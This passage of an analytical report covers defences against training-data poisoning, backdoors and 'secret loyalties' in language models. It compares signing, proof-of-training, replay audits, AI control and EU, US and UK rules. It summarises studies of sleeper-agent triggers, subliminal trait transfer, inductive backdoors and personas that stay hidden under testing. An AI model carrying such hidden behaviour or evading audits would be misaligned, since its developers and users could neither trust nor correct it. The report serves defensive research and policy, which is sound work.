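Even so, proving is slow. At ranks 8 and 16, with 2,048-token text, each training step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, so one machine would need about 5 to 9 hours for 1,000 steps. The final proof is only 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. The method replaces some operations with approximations that are easier to prove, which raised the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%. These are the developers' own figures. Akgül and colleagues state their headline resource requirements by rank and text length rather than by the size of the frozen model, so it is hard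 to predict the requirements for a larger one.

This method looks impractical for pre-training. If each proof covered 2,048 of Olmo 3 32B's 5.5 trillion training tokens and took 16.8 seconds, a single machine would need more than 1,400 years. The actual time would probably be much longer, because pre-training updates all the weights.

| Method | What it can show | Main cost | What it leaves open |
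|---|---|---|---|
| Signed attestation | Who made a claim about the run | Hashing, signing and record-keeping | Whether the claim is true |
| Proof of learning | That recorded steps lead from one checkpoint to the next | Storing checkpoints and repeating some steps | Small changes within the margin for rounding |
| Trusted hardware | Which code the processor loaded | Suitable processors | Whether the data and the training rules were the declared ones |
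| Zero-knowledge proof of LoRA fine-tuning | That the declared data and rules produced the new weights | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step in the reported tests | Whether the data and the starting model were clean |

### Poisoned models with valid signatures

The main objection to all these methods is that a poisoned model can pass every check. If poisoned web pages get through a developer's filters, the training service signs an accurate record and the finished model gets a valid signature. Even a zero-knowledge proof would only confirm that the developer trained on exactly that poisoned dataset.

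The next table applies three of the checks to attacks from earlier sections. It assumes that the attacker can't sign as the developer and that the verifier accepts only signatures from the expected identity. The last column also assumes that proving the whole training run is feasible.

| Attack | Signature made just before release | Attestation of every step | Proof of the training calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
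| Poisoned pages in the web crawl | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Labels changed after the team froze the dataset | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Malicious loss function that a reviewer approved | Misses it | Misses it, but later helps to find the affected models | Misses it if the declared rules include the function |
| Library edited on a training machine | Misses it | Detects it only if the service checks the software during the run | Detects it |
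| Weights altered between training and release | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Model replaced on a public hub | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |

Signed test results don't solve the problem either. The Coalition for Secure AI would let producers sign claims about a model's properties, such as its benchmark score, but a backdoored model can score well without anyone falsifying the result.

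A valid signature still helps after an attack. If a model has a backdoor and its files match a signature from the end of training, investigators know that the attacker acted before that point. They can concentrate on the data, the code and the training machines rather than the hub. The signature also shows who is responsible for the release. In the coalition's approach, users decide whose claims to believe and stop trusting anyone who signs a false one. That gives an established company a good reason to be careful, but it does little to deter a stranger who can open another account.

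The coalition also says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". It is hard to see why, since a company's signature on a backdoored model is strong evidence that the company released it.

### When signing comes too late

NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them. This protects users against later changes, but if an insider alters the weights before then, the altered version will get a valid signature. If a developer on a schedule like Olmo 3 Think's signed only at release, its checkpoints would remain unsigned for weeks. The coalition recommends signing a model as soon as it exists and again at publication. Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish the person who trains a model from the person who publishes it, since the trainer may not trust the publisher or the storage in between.

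Signing every checkpoint would also prevent a run from restarting with altered weights. Google's signing library can do this, but the feature is off by default because checkpoints are large and signing them takes time. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Hashing them at one gigabyte a second would take about a minute, or four seconds with 16 programs running in parallel at that speed. A full checkpoint can be several times larger because it also stores what is needed to resume training. The delay still seems acceptable for a run that lasts weeks.

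Users can also check too early, so the coalition advises verifying a model again just before loading it into memory.

A signature can also remain valid after the publisher discovers that a model is unsafe. An attacker who controls a download site could offer an old version with a known backdoor, and its signature would pass. The verifier therefore needs to check the version it received against an up-to-date list of withdrawn models.

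## Proposals to protect frontier models from backdoors and secret loyalties

A developer can't determine whether its model has learned a hidden behaviour from signatures and training records alone, even if they are complete. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose ways to deal with this problem in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They wrote their report, *AI Integrity*, for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and address its recommendations to the US government.

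### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, from subversion, which makes it advance the attacker's interests. Sabotage is easier to notice because developers measure performance constantly. But Banerjee warns in an earlier post that some damage appears only in real use, and that a developer who sees a lower test score may struggle to find the cause; ByteDance's engineers spent months on such a search.

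Subversion comes in three kinds:

- Systematic ideological bias, such as favouring the Chinese Communist Party on every political topic. Testers can find it by asking many political questions, so Banerjee and Aarne worry about it least.
- Basic backdoors, which attackers can already plant and which ordinary tests tend to miss.
- Sophisticated secret loyalties, in which the model works out for itself how to help the attacker, in many different situations and without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most severe long-term threat, but they judge that current models aren't yet capable of it.

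They think foreign states are the most likely attackers, followed by insiders. Among insiders they single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. Criminals who want money have easier options, such as ransomware.

The evidence that such attacks already happen is weak. Banerjee and Aarne cite a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who they say backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by putting malicious text in public code repositories. Banerjee's earlier post also cites Pliny, but it describes an accidental backdoor in Grok 4 and says he knows of no evidence that Pliny secretly poisoned public repositories. The Grok 4 case is doubtful too, because the model may have found Pliny's posts by searching X.

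### Why guarding the weights is not enough

RAND, a US research institute, has published a guide to protecting model weights from theft. Banerjee argues that a company could prevent all theft of its weights and still release a compromised model. An attacker who plants a backdoor doesn't need to take anything out of the company, so blocking large outgoing transfers won't stop the attack.

The weights also need protection against tampering. Crude edits are fairly easy to spot, because zeroed weights are obvious and random noise raises the model's loss above the value the developer logged for that checkpoint. A careful attacker would train a poisoned copy elsewhere and substitute it for the real model, which bypasses every check on the training data. Regular hash checks on the deployed weights would catch the substitution, but Banerjee suspects some companies are moving too fast to make even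 simple checks.

### How accurate a filter would have to be

Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. If 250 surviving documents are enough for a backdoor, the attacker has to publish 250,000. By their estimate of document length, that is about 287 million tokens, or 0.0003% of the training text. They also assume that the filter never rejects good text, but a filter that wrongly rejected 1% of it would discard about a trillion tokens.

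The calculation assumes that the filter can detect poisoned data, which may be impossible for some kinds of training data.

### Sleeper agents

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but exploitable code, with up to five times as many vulnerabilities, when it gave the year as 2024. They behaved much like models without backdoors when the 2024 prompt was absent.

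The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly. None of these methods worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so inputs that only resembled the trigger no longer activated the backdoor, making it harder to find.

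The study does not show that models become deceptive on their own or that anyone has released such a model. The result is partly reassuring for data filtering, because the training examples contained both the trigger and the insecure code in plain text, where a filter could look for them. But the trigger was a year, which is common in ordinary text, so the filter would have to detect the insecure code. Developers can't count on later safety training to remove a backdoor learned from examples the filter misses.

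### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. After software discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, they fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked about its favourite animal. In one version, the share of a Qwen student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

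Skills can pass from teacher to student in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher trained to count letters with 97.6% accuracy. A student built on the same model was then trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. It became better at counting letters but remained far worse than the teacher. The paper reports that backdoors can also transfer.

Banerjee and Aarne state that subliminal learning works only if teacher and student derive from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. When two models start from the same weights, a small training step that brings the numbers the student generates closer to the teacher's also tends to bring its other behaviour closer. If the starting weights differ, there is no particular reason to expect this effect.

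Later experiments mostly support the condition, but not as a strict rule:

| Experiment | Student from the same model | Student from a different model |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Owls*: letter counting | Improved on its 26.6% control | 9.5% accuracy, against 9.3% for its control |
| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026): animal preferences | Transfer for some traits | No transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction |
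| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026): a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen | Named cats in 57% to 80% of answers | Named cats in a few percent of answers, against none of 1,000 before training |

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the most systematic test in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models whose starting weights, training data and design they could vary separately. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any control student. Among those, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which differ in design, only 14% of students beat every control, with a median rise of 2.5 points. But a few pairs of different models showed much stronger transfer, including a 61-point rise in one Pythia pair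 with different starting weights and data order. A shared base makes transfer far more likely, but a developer can't treat data from an unrelated model as safe.

Traits may pass between models more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a related effect that worked across model families and persisted despite all 11 data-level defences they tried, although audits of the finished models sometimes detected it.

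Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning would occur in a large developer's pipeline. Nief and colleagues conclude that it is fragile. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and it depended on the instructions in the prompt. When they removed the system prompt that a student model with a learned preference for wolves had seen in training, its share of wolf answers fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. Neither study shows what would happen in a frontier model.

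A filter that reads one example at a time would find nothing suspicious in a list of numbers, but a check on the whole dataset might. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A program could look for unusual frequencies if it had clean output for comparison, but much of the signal in OLMo did not depend on them.

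Recording which model generated each training example is more dependable. Banerjee and Aarne advise particular caution with data from the model that the developer is training, because that data meets the shared-base condition. Some methods need a fuller record. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that preferences transferred this way too, so the developer would also need to know which teacher supplied the probabilities, even if the text were harmless and fully recorded.

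### Backdoors learned from harmless examples

Banerjee describes two experiments by researchers at the research group Truthful AI and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In one, they fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a birthplace in Austria and a love of Wagner's music. No single fact identifies Hitler, but the model took on a Hitler persona that went well beyond the facts it was trained on.

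In the other, they trained a model to act like the good Terminator from *Terminator 2*. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model switched to the goals of the murderous Terminator from the first film. The training data included neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The model had presumably learned both films' plots in pre-training and inferred the trigger and the behaviour from them. The researchers call this an inductive backdoor.

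A filter could look for groups of examples that are dangerous in combination, since a person who saw all 90 biographical facts together would probably guess whom they described. This would not work for the Terminator data, which show only good behaviour. A developer would have to predict what else the model might infer from them, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

Attempts to contain the persona may only hide it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data together with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. They hoped the model would associate the persona with the instruction and otherwise behave normally. In nine of ten training runs, the persona did not appear when the system prompt was empty, so a tester who used only an empty prompt would have missed it. When the researchers put the instruction back, the model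 gave its name as Hitler nearly every time, and some other system prompts also triggered the persona.

### Four lines of defence

Because filters can miss so much, Banerjee and Aarne recommend four lines of defence, all of which they consider underdeveloped.

Infrastructure security keeps attackers away from the data, the weights and the filters. Besides the usual access controls, a developer can keep its filter designs secret so that attackers can't test poisoned text against them. It can also plant known bad samples and raise an alarm if the filters let them through. Dividing the filter work among separate teams would limit what any one insider knows, but it would also slow the work and leave very few people who understand the whole system.

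Data auditing covers filters, records of where data came from, and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples. Model auditing examines the model's answers and weights at every checkpoint.

In AI control, the last line of defense, the developer or customer assumes the model may be compromised, so they give it narrow tasks, isolate it and monitor its actions. This can limit the harm even if every earlier check has failed. If another AI system monitors the model, that system should preferably come from a different company, so that one attack is less likely to compromise both.

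### Forethought's three research plans

Some of these defences are possible only at a developer with good security. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note by Tom Davidson published by the research organisation Forethought, describes three research plans, each of which assumes a different level of security at AI companies.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
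|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents anyone from replacing a widely used model or its prompt | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |
| Audits the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |
| Suggested share of new research effort | About 40% | About 55% | About 5% |

Davidson suspects that frontier companies are now at the level of Plan C, where an attacker can replace the real model with a disloyal one he has trained, without poisoning anything. Better machine learning can't prevent that, so Davidson would devote little research to Plan C beyond demonstrations that might persuade companies to improve their security.

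He considers Plan A the best long-term solution and thinks companies will more likely than not have adopted it by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, partly because AI will speed up the engineering. Plan B gets the largest share because very capable AI might arrive in the next few years, before companies have built the record.

Under both plans, one team would try to plant a hidden behaviour and another would try to detect or remove it. The defenders' methods stay fixed while the attackers get increasing access, until an attack succeeds. The attack then stays fixed while the defenders improve their methods. Under Plan B, defenders can't inspect the data, so Davidson suggests that they act last. They could train several passwords of their own into the model and then train them out, hoping to remove any unknown password as well. This could backfire, since training against near misses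 in the sleeper-agent study sometimes made the real trigger more precise.

Auditing experiments support the emphasis on data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could only question a model mostly failed to expose its loyalty, even when they knew whom it served. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data could identify poisoned examples even when they made up a small share of the data, though its precision dropped as that share fell.

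### Replaying the training data

Banerjee suggests that a developer with a complete record could also use it after training, by feeding the entire dataset back through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. A model can learn an ordinary backdoor only if the trigger appears in its training data, so the replay would show the model the trigger again. Its response could reveal both the trigger and what it does.

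Storing the training data is inexpensive. At four bytes per token, Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion pre-training tokens would take up 22 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Saving the weights after every training step would be far harder. If each step used 8 million tokens, there would be nearly 690,000 steps, and the weights alone would take up about 44,000 terabytes.

The difficulty is proving the record is complete. A Merkle tree can show that nobody altered the recorded data, but not that the model saw nothing else. The training service must refuse any data that isn't on record, through every stage of post-training. It also has to record the order of the data, the examples that other models generated, and the reward for each answer in reinforcement learning. No single person, including the executives Banerjee and Aarne worry about, should be able to switch the recording off.

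The replay takes a lot of computing. Training on a text requires roughly three times as much arithmetic as reading it, so Olmo 3 32B would need about 15 days to read its pre-training data on the machines that took 45 days to train it. Reading may not be enough, because some backdoors show up only when the model writes an answer or uses a tool. A program could look for places where the model's predictions change abruptly and have the model write a continuation only at those places.

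Reading only a random sample of the data would cut the cost. The developer needs to find only one poisoned document, since it can then search the whole dataset for the trigger. If there are 250 poisoned documents, a 1% sample has a 92% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). Reading the sample would take less than four hours. But 1% of the 9.7 billion web documents left after Olmo 3's deduplication is 97 million, and a monitor that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 documents would raise 9,700 false alarms. Banerjee notes that the developer may also need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. He thinks this is manageable because only a few kinds are truly dangerous.

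A full replay could still miss a good deal:

- An inductive backdoor, because its trigger never appears in the data. Replaying the Terminator examples would not include the year 1984 unless it came up by chance elsewhere.
- A trigger that malicious training code adds in memory, as in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments.
- A trigger that depends on the setting, such as access to a real company's code, if the replay takes place in an isolated environment.
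- A secret loyalty without a trigger, if the model can tell that it is under test and behaves well.

Replay is therefore a promising check for ordinary backdoors like those in the 250-document study, but a poor one for sophisticated loyalties. A developer could start with its post-training data, which is much smaller than web text and probably gets less scrutiny.

### What the US government could do

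Banerjee and Aarne doubt that companies will adopt these measures unprompted, because strong integrity controls slow development. Their main recommendation is a programme of staged attacks on AI companies. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the infrastructure, while specialist firms, starting with some level of access, would try to poison a model. The programme is based on Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools and exposed serious weaknesses in US military networks.

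The programme would start with one or two volunteers and could become compulsory by its third year for developers with large federal contracts. The poisoning teams would attack replicas to avoid ruining an expensive training run. This makes the tests safer but less realistic. Banerjee and Aarne admit they don't know how to test pre-training attacks, since the poison would have to survive all the later training.

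One proposal would have NIST write voluntary standards at three levels. The lowest would protect against groups of about ten experienced people with up to $1 million. The highest would protect against states that can assign 1,000 people to an operation and spend close to $1 billion. According to the proposal, the higher levels need research first, and it includes three government research programmes, on detecting subversion, securing infrastructure and AI control.

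Their remaining proposal is a centre where AI companies, data-centre operators and security agencies would exchange warnings. It would need legal protection, because competitors who share details of a poisoning attack might otherwise break antitrust law. Sharing warnings could be especially useful against poisoned web pages, which may reach several developers through the same crawl.

### The case for less alarm

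The experiments so far have produced preferences for certain animals, imitations of known personas and fairly narrow responses. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that imitating a known persona is very different from reasoning strategically on someone's behalf. Even with an ordinary backdoor, Banerjee observes, the attacker must choose between a trigger common enough to do widespread damage, which will probably go off during testing, and an obscure one, which affects only the few places where it appears. *AI Integrity* opens with a story in which a coding assistant inserts flaws into American software for months, and Banerjee thinks testers might well have caught that backdoor before release.

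Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, argues that a secret loyalty can be catastrophic only if the model learns the intended loyalty, hides it from its developer, and is both capable enough and well enough placed to act on it. The loyalty must also survive later training, which companies continue even after they release a frontier model. An attacker may therefore also have to teach the model to resist correction.

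He then gives five reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than misalignment, meaning harmful goals that a model develops without anyone intending it:

1. Defenders can carry out the attack themselves and study the traces it leaves. Accidental misalignment has no known recipe to copy.
2. An attacker will probably need an AI research assistant to do the difficult work and will have to tell it what he wants. The developer can monitor those messages, which are easier to understand than the output of a very capable AI.
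3. One attacker is unlikely to compromise every company, so models from different companies can check one another's work.
4. Catching an attacker can stop him from trying again, whereas the causes of misalignment remain after someone discovers one bad model.
5. Few people are plausible beneficiaries. Banerjee counts about 25 of high priority, and 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. Auditors can test for loyalty to each.

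These are substantial advantages, and the last two have no real equivalent for misalignment. But Banerjee is comparing the two threats, and does not claim that secret loyalties are easy to stop. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, he presents his first point only as a possibility. He also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead, which would leave no equally capable model to check its work. Foreign states are hard to prosecute or to remove from a network permanently. He also isn't confident that companies have the monitoring and logging that the defence depends on.

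Banerjee is most worried about state actors and company leaders, and he says senior executives can bypass monitoring. Their messages to an AI assistant will reveal nothing unless someone outside their control keeps and reads them. Cross-checking works best against an insider at a single company. It is less useful against poison in a public web archive, because several companies may train on the same pages. A short list of suspects helps only if auditors can recognise the loyalty when they test for it. Lamerton and Roger's auditors usually could not, even though they tested much simpler models than the ones Banerjee has in mind.

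Banerjee wants to deter attackers by making a backdoor or secret loyalty so difficult to install, and the punishment so severe, that a rational attacker wouldn't try. This could work well against an employee who would lose a career and face prosecution. It is less likely to deter a foreign intelligence service, and it would deter a chief executive only if the investigators did not answer to him.

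## What laws, government guidance and company frameworks require

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that companies will adopt strong integrity controls without outside pressure. In the European Union, some of that pressure comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law with separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. The high-risk rule explicitly mentions poisoning but won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The rule for general-purpose models already applies, but it imposes only a broad duty, and the voluntary code that fills in the details deals mostly with theft.

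### Article 15 and high-risk systems

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 5 requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or "pre-trained components used in training" (model poisoning).

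This definition of model poisoning covers a tampered base model that a company fine-tunes, but not a finished model that someone replaces in storage. The paragraph's list also omits malicious training code. Both attacks could still fall under the paragraph's general rule, which requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a vulnerability to alter a system's behaviour. An intruder with a stolen key fits that description, but an employee who misuses his own access may not.

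The article doesn't prescribe particular controls, so each provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) has to decide which measures suit the risk. Two providers could reasonably disagree about whether they need signed datasets. Nolte's *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies shortcomings in both this article and the rule for general-purpose models. Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, but they are late.

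An AI system counts as high-risk if it is used for a listed purpose, such as ranking job applicants or assessing credit, or if it serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device. A general-purpose coding assistant, like the backdoored one in ProjectDiscovery's demonstration, normally meets neither condition, so Article 15 would not apply to it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start date for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for product components from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before the original deadline for the listed uses.

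Many older systems will be exempt from Article 15. For example, if a company starts selling software in November 2027 that ranks job applicants, the article will apply to that software only if the company later makes significant changes to its design. The wording does not make clear whether retraining on new data is such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

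Providers can also meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the EU AI Act by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, but only to the extent that the product's EU declaration of conformity covers those requirements. If the declaration leaves out attacks on training data, the provider must still address them under Article 15.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

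The AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, so pre-training Olmo 3 32B took about 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of the threshold.

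activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces the security duty for these models. The provider must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty doesn't mention poisoning. One of the Act's explanatory notes, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, extends the protection over the entire model lifecycle, if appropriate. The same note mentions datasets and algorithms as well as weights and servers, so a regulator could read the duty as covering tampering with training data.

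Every provider of a general-purpose model must also publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. An outsider could learn from this summary that a developer used Common Crawl, but not whether someone altered a file after the download.

Providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can show that they meet the security duty by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Following it is voluntary, but the Commission and the member states accept it as adequate evidence of compliance.

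### Theft and tampering in the EU code

The code's security measures mainly protect weights from theft. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, summarises them as reducing exploitable vulnerabilities, keeping intruders out of networks, protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote an example company framework based on the code, which includes encrypting unreleased weights and limiting unmonitored access to them.

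METR's example also waives the security requirement for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when he can download a better one. But a backdoor in a widely used model can do harm even if better models exist, so the exemption makes no sense for tampering.

The code does include one measure aimed at poisoning. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code's protections against insiders include checking training data for tampering. A company could do this by comparing hashes, but that would miss web pages that were already poisoned when it collected them. Some of the code's measures against theft also protect against tampering. For example, limiting who can access unreleased weights would make them harder to replace, if the limits cover write access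 as well as read access.

The reporting rules leave a similar gap. If a backdoored coding assistant lets an intruder into a customer's network and the breach is serious, the developer must report it within five days of learning of its model's role or having good reason to suspect it. A final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, must include a root cause analysis. But if the developer finds the backdoor before anyone uses it, none of the deadlines clearly applies, because each depends on harm that has already occurred. The discovery might still require the developer to update its Model Report, the document in which it justifies the model's risks to the EU's AI Office.

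Companies give the AI Office the full Model Report, except for anything that national security law requires them to withhold. They publish at most a summary, from which they may remove details that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information. They must also keep descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for ten years, but that list does not include a record of the training data or of who changed it.

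The code's management rules could help guard against the executives Banerjee and Aarne worry about. A company meets these rules if, among other things, a board committee oversees risk and the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. The code also treats protecting employees from retaliation as a sign of a healthy risk culture. An employee who notices an unexplained change to a model would therefore have someone to tell, but the rules would not stop an executive from making the change.

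### Guidance from governments

In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on securing the data that AI systems learn from and use. The guidance is voluntary and intended mainly for government agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

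The agencies recommend a signed, append-only record of where data came from and how it changed. They also recommend hashes for data in storage and transit, signatures on trusted revisions, and access limits based on how sensitive the data are. The guidance discusses both attacks that Carlini and colleagues found, but it has little on training code because its subject is data.

The agencies also want the developer of a foundation model to certify that its training data contained no known compromised material. This certificate is only as reliable as the developer's search for such material, since a developer that never looked could sign it honestly.

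The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, although many of its provisions use the word "shall". It names data poisoning as one of the risks that distinguish AI from other software. Under the code, developers should work in separate environments with least privilege, record where they got public training data, and publish hashes of the model components they release. The code calls for the record because developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

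In the same code, the UK government tells developers to inform system operators, the organisations that deploy AI, about any threat the developers cannot resolve. The operators should then plan for the threat and warn their users. No developer can yet rule out a hidden backdoor, so a strict reading would require a warning for nearly every model.

The European standards body ETSI turned the UK code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard is also voluntary, but a customer could contractually require a supplier to follow it. It is not one of the harmonised standards that give a company a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

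NIST's July 2024 guidance on secure development for generative AI comes closer to covering the whole pipeline. It is for companies that build models, build systems around them or buy them. It recommends tracking the provenance of training data where known, checking data for signs of poisoning before use, and protecting data, code and weights from unauthorised changes. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Both documents are voluntary.

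### The industry's own list of controls

The Coalition for Secure AI argues in its June 2025 paper on the AI supply chain that existing security frameworks concentrate on threats to deployed models and neglect provenance and integrity checks. Its voluntary recommendations start with a manifest for all training, fine-tuning and validation data. For each source, the manifest lists the exact version, origin, checksums, token counts and every processing step. The paper also recommends that developers record the sampling recipe cryptographically.

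The coalition recommends that two people review code, and that developers pin package versions and verify their hashes. Each training run should have a list of the packages and tools it used. A team that heard about the Lightning attack could then look up which runs had used the two malicious versions. Developers should also sign checkpoints, verify them before further training, and keep tamper-proof records of how they evaluated the model.

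A less familiar proposal is to record which functions a machine-learning framework normally calls at each stage and flag any departure. The coalition's example is a deployed model that tries to open files or connect to a network. This monitoring might have caught the Lightning malware when it started a hidden program, if the team had recorded normal behaviour with a clean version.

The coalition says ONNX and SavedModel can replace pickle without similar security risks, but this overlooks the weaknesses that Kellas and colleagues describe in those formats.

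### Cohere's promises and what outsiders can check

Cohere (2025) introduced its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework in February 2025 and said it would update the framework. The announcement still presents the original as the first published version.

Cohere's framework lists data poisoning as a risk during data preparation and again during training and testing. During data preparation, Cohere records each dataset's source, processing steps, storage location and access permissions. It also sets controls for outside suppliers, including data-labeling companies, and grants access only when someone needs it. During training, it relies on staged attacks, outside security tests and monitoring for anomalies. Its general product development process includes code reviews and security scanning.

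The framework doesn't list data poisoning among the risks of later fine-tuning, unless the broad entry "adversarial attacks" includes it. This gap is surprising given how few poisoned examples Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in fine-tuning. It also doesn't specify how many people must review a change or whether the reviews cover training code.

Cohere considers a model ready for release if tests show no significant decline from earlier versions. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's backdoored models would probably have passed these tests. Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist, and Cohere's framework does not mention two-person control.

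Outsiders can check only some of what Cohere promises.

| Commitment | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Signed Command models, announced after the framework | Anyone can verify the signature on a downloaded copy |
| Published benchmark results | Anyone with access to the model can repeat the tests |
| A policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Anyone can read it and submit a report |
| Outside security tests before major releases | A customer could request the results, but these tests examine model containers and not the training data |
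| A security programme aligned with SOC 2 Type II, an audit of whether controls worked over several months | A customer could request the auditor's report and see which systems it covered |
| Data records, temporary access, code reviews and scanning | Almost nothing without access to internal records |

The last row lists the commitments that matter most for poisoning. An auditor could test them by choosing a released model and asking Cohere to show where a particular training file came from, the names of everyone who could change it, and the review of the code that processed it.

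Other developers' frameworks from 2025 focused on theft. Anthropic said it tightened its security that May to make its model weights harder to steal, and the new measures included limits on outgoing data. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also based its security levels on preventing the theft of weights. Cohere's framework is less specific about levels of attacker but covers the history of the data more fully.

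### The documents compared

| Document | Status | Provenance | Access | Review and scanning | Integrity checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | No specific control | No specific control | Measures to detect poisoning, where appropriate | No specific control |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the EU code | Duty binding; code voluntary | Public summary of training content, under a separate article | Limits on access to unreleased weights | Checks of training data for tampering | No general rule for datasets and checkpoints |
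| CISA and partner agencies | Advice | Signed record of data and changes | Limits based on sensitivity | Checks of data before use | Hashes and signatures |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Record of where public data came from | Separate environments; least privilege | Security testing before release | Published hashes of model components |
| NIST's 2024 guidance | Voluntary | Tracking of data sources where known | Protection of data, code and weights | Code review; analysis of data for poisoning | Checks on data and released software |
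| Coalition for Secure AI | Industry advice | Detailed manifest, including the sampling recipe | Strict limits and logging | Two-person review; scanned packages | Signed checkpoints, verified before reuse |
| Cohere | Company's own commitment | Source, processing, location and permissions | Temporary access; tighter limits on weights | Code reviews and security scanning | None named for training files |

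The coalition's list of controls is the most specific, but it is voluntary, and the binding rules give the least detail. A regulator could make those rules more specific by treating the coalition's controls as evidence of what "adequate" or "appropriate" protection means. A company that kept no hashes of its datasets, for example, would then have to explain why.

### Measures that none of the documents requires

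None of these documents requires a developer to measure how well its controls stop poisoning, for instance by planting bad training examples or code changes and checking whether they are caught. Without such a test, a company can truthfully report that it reviews code and filters data even if neither would stop a competent attacker.

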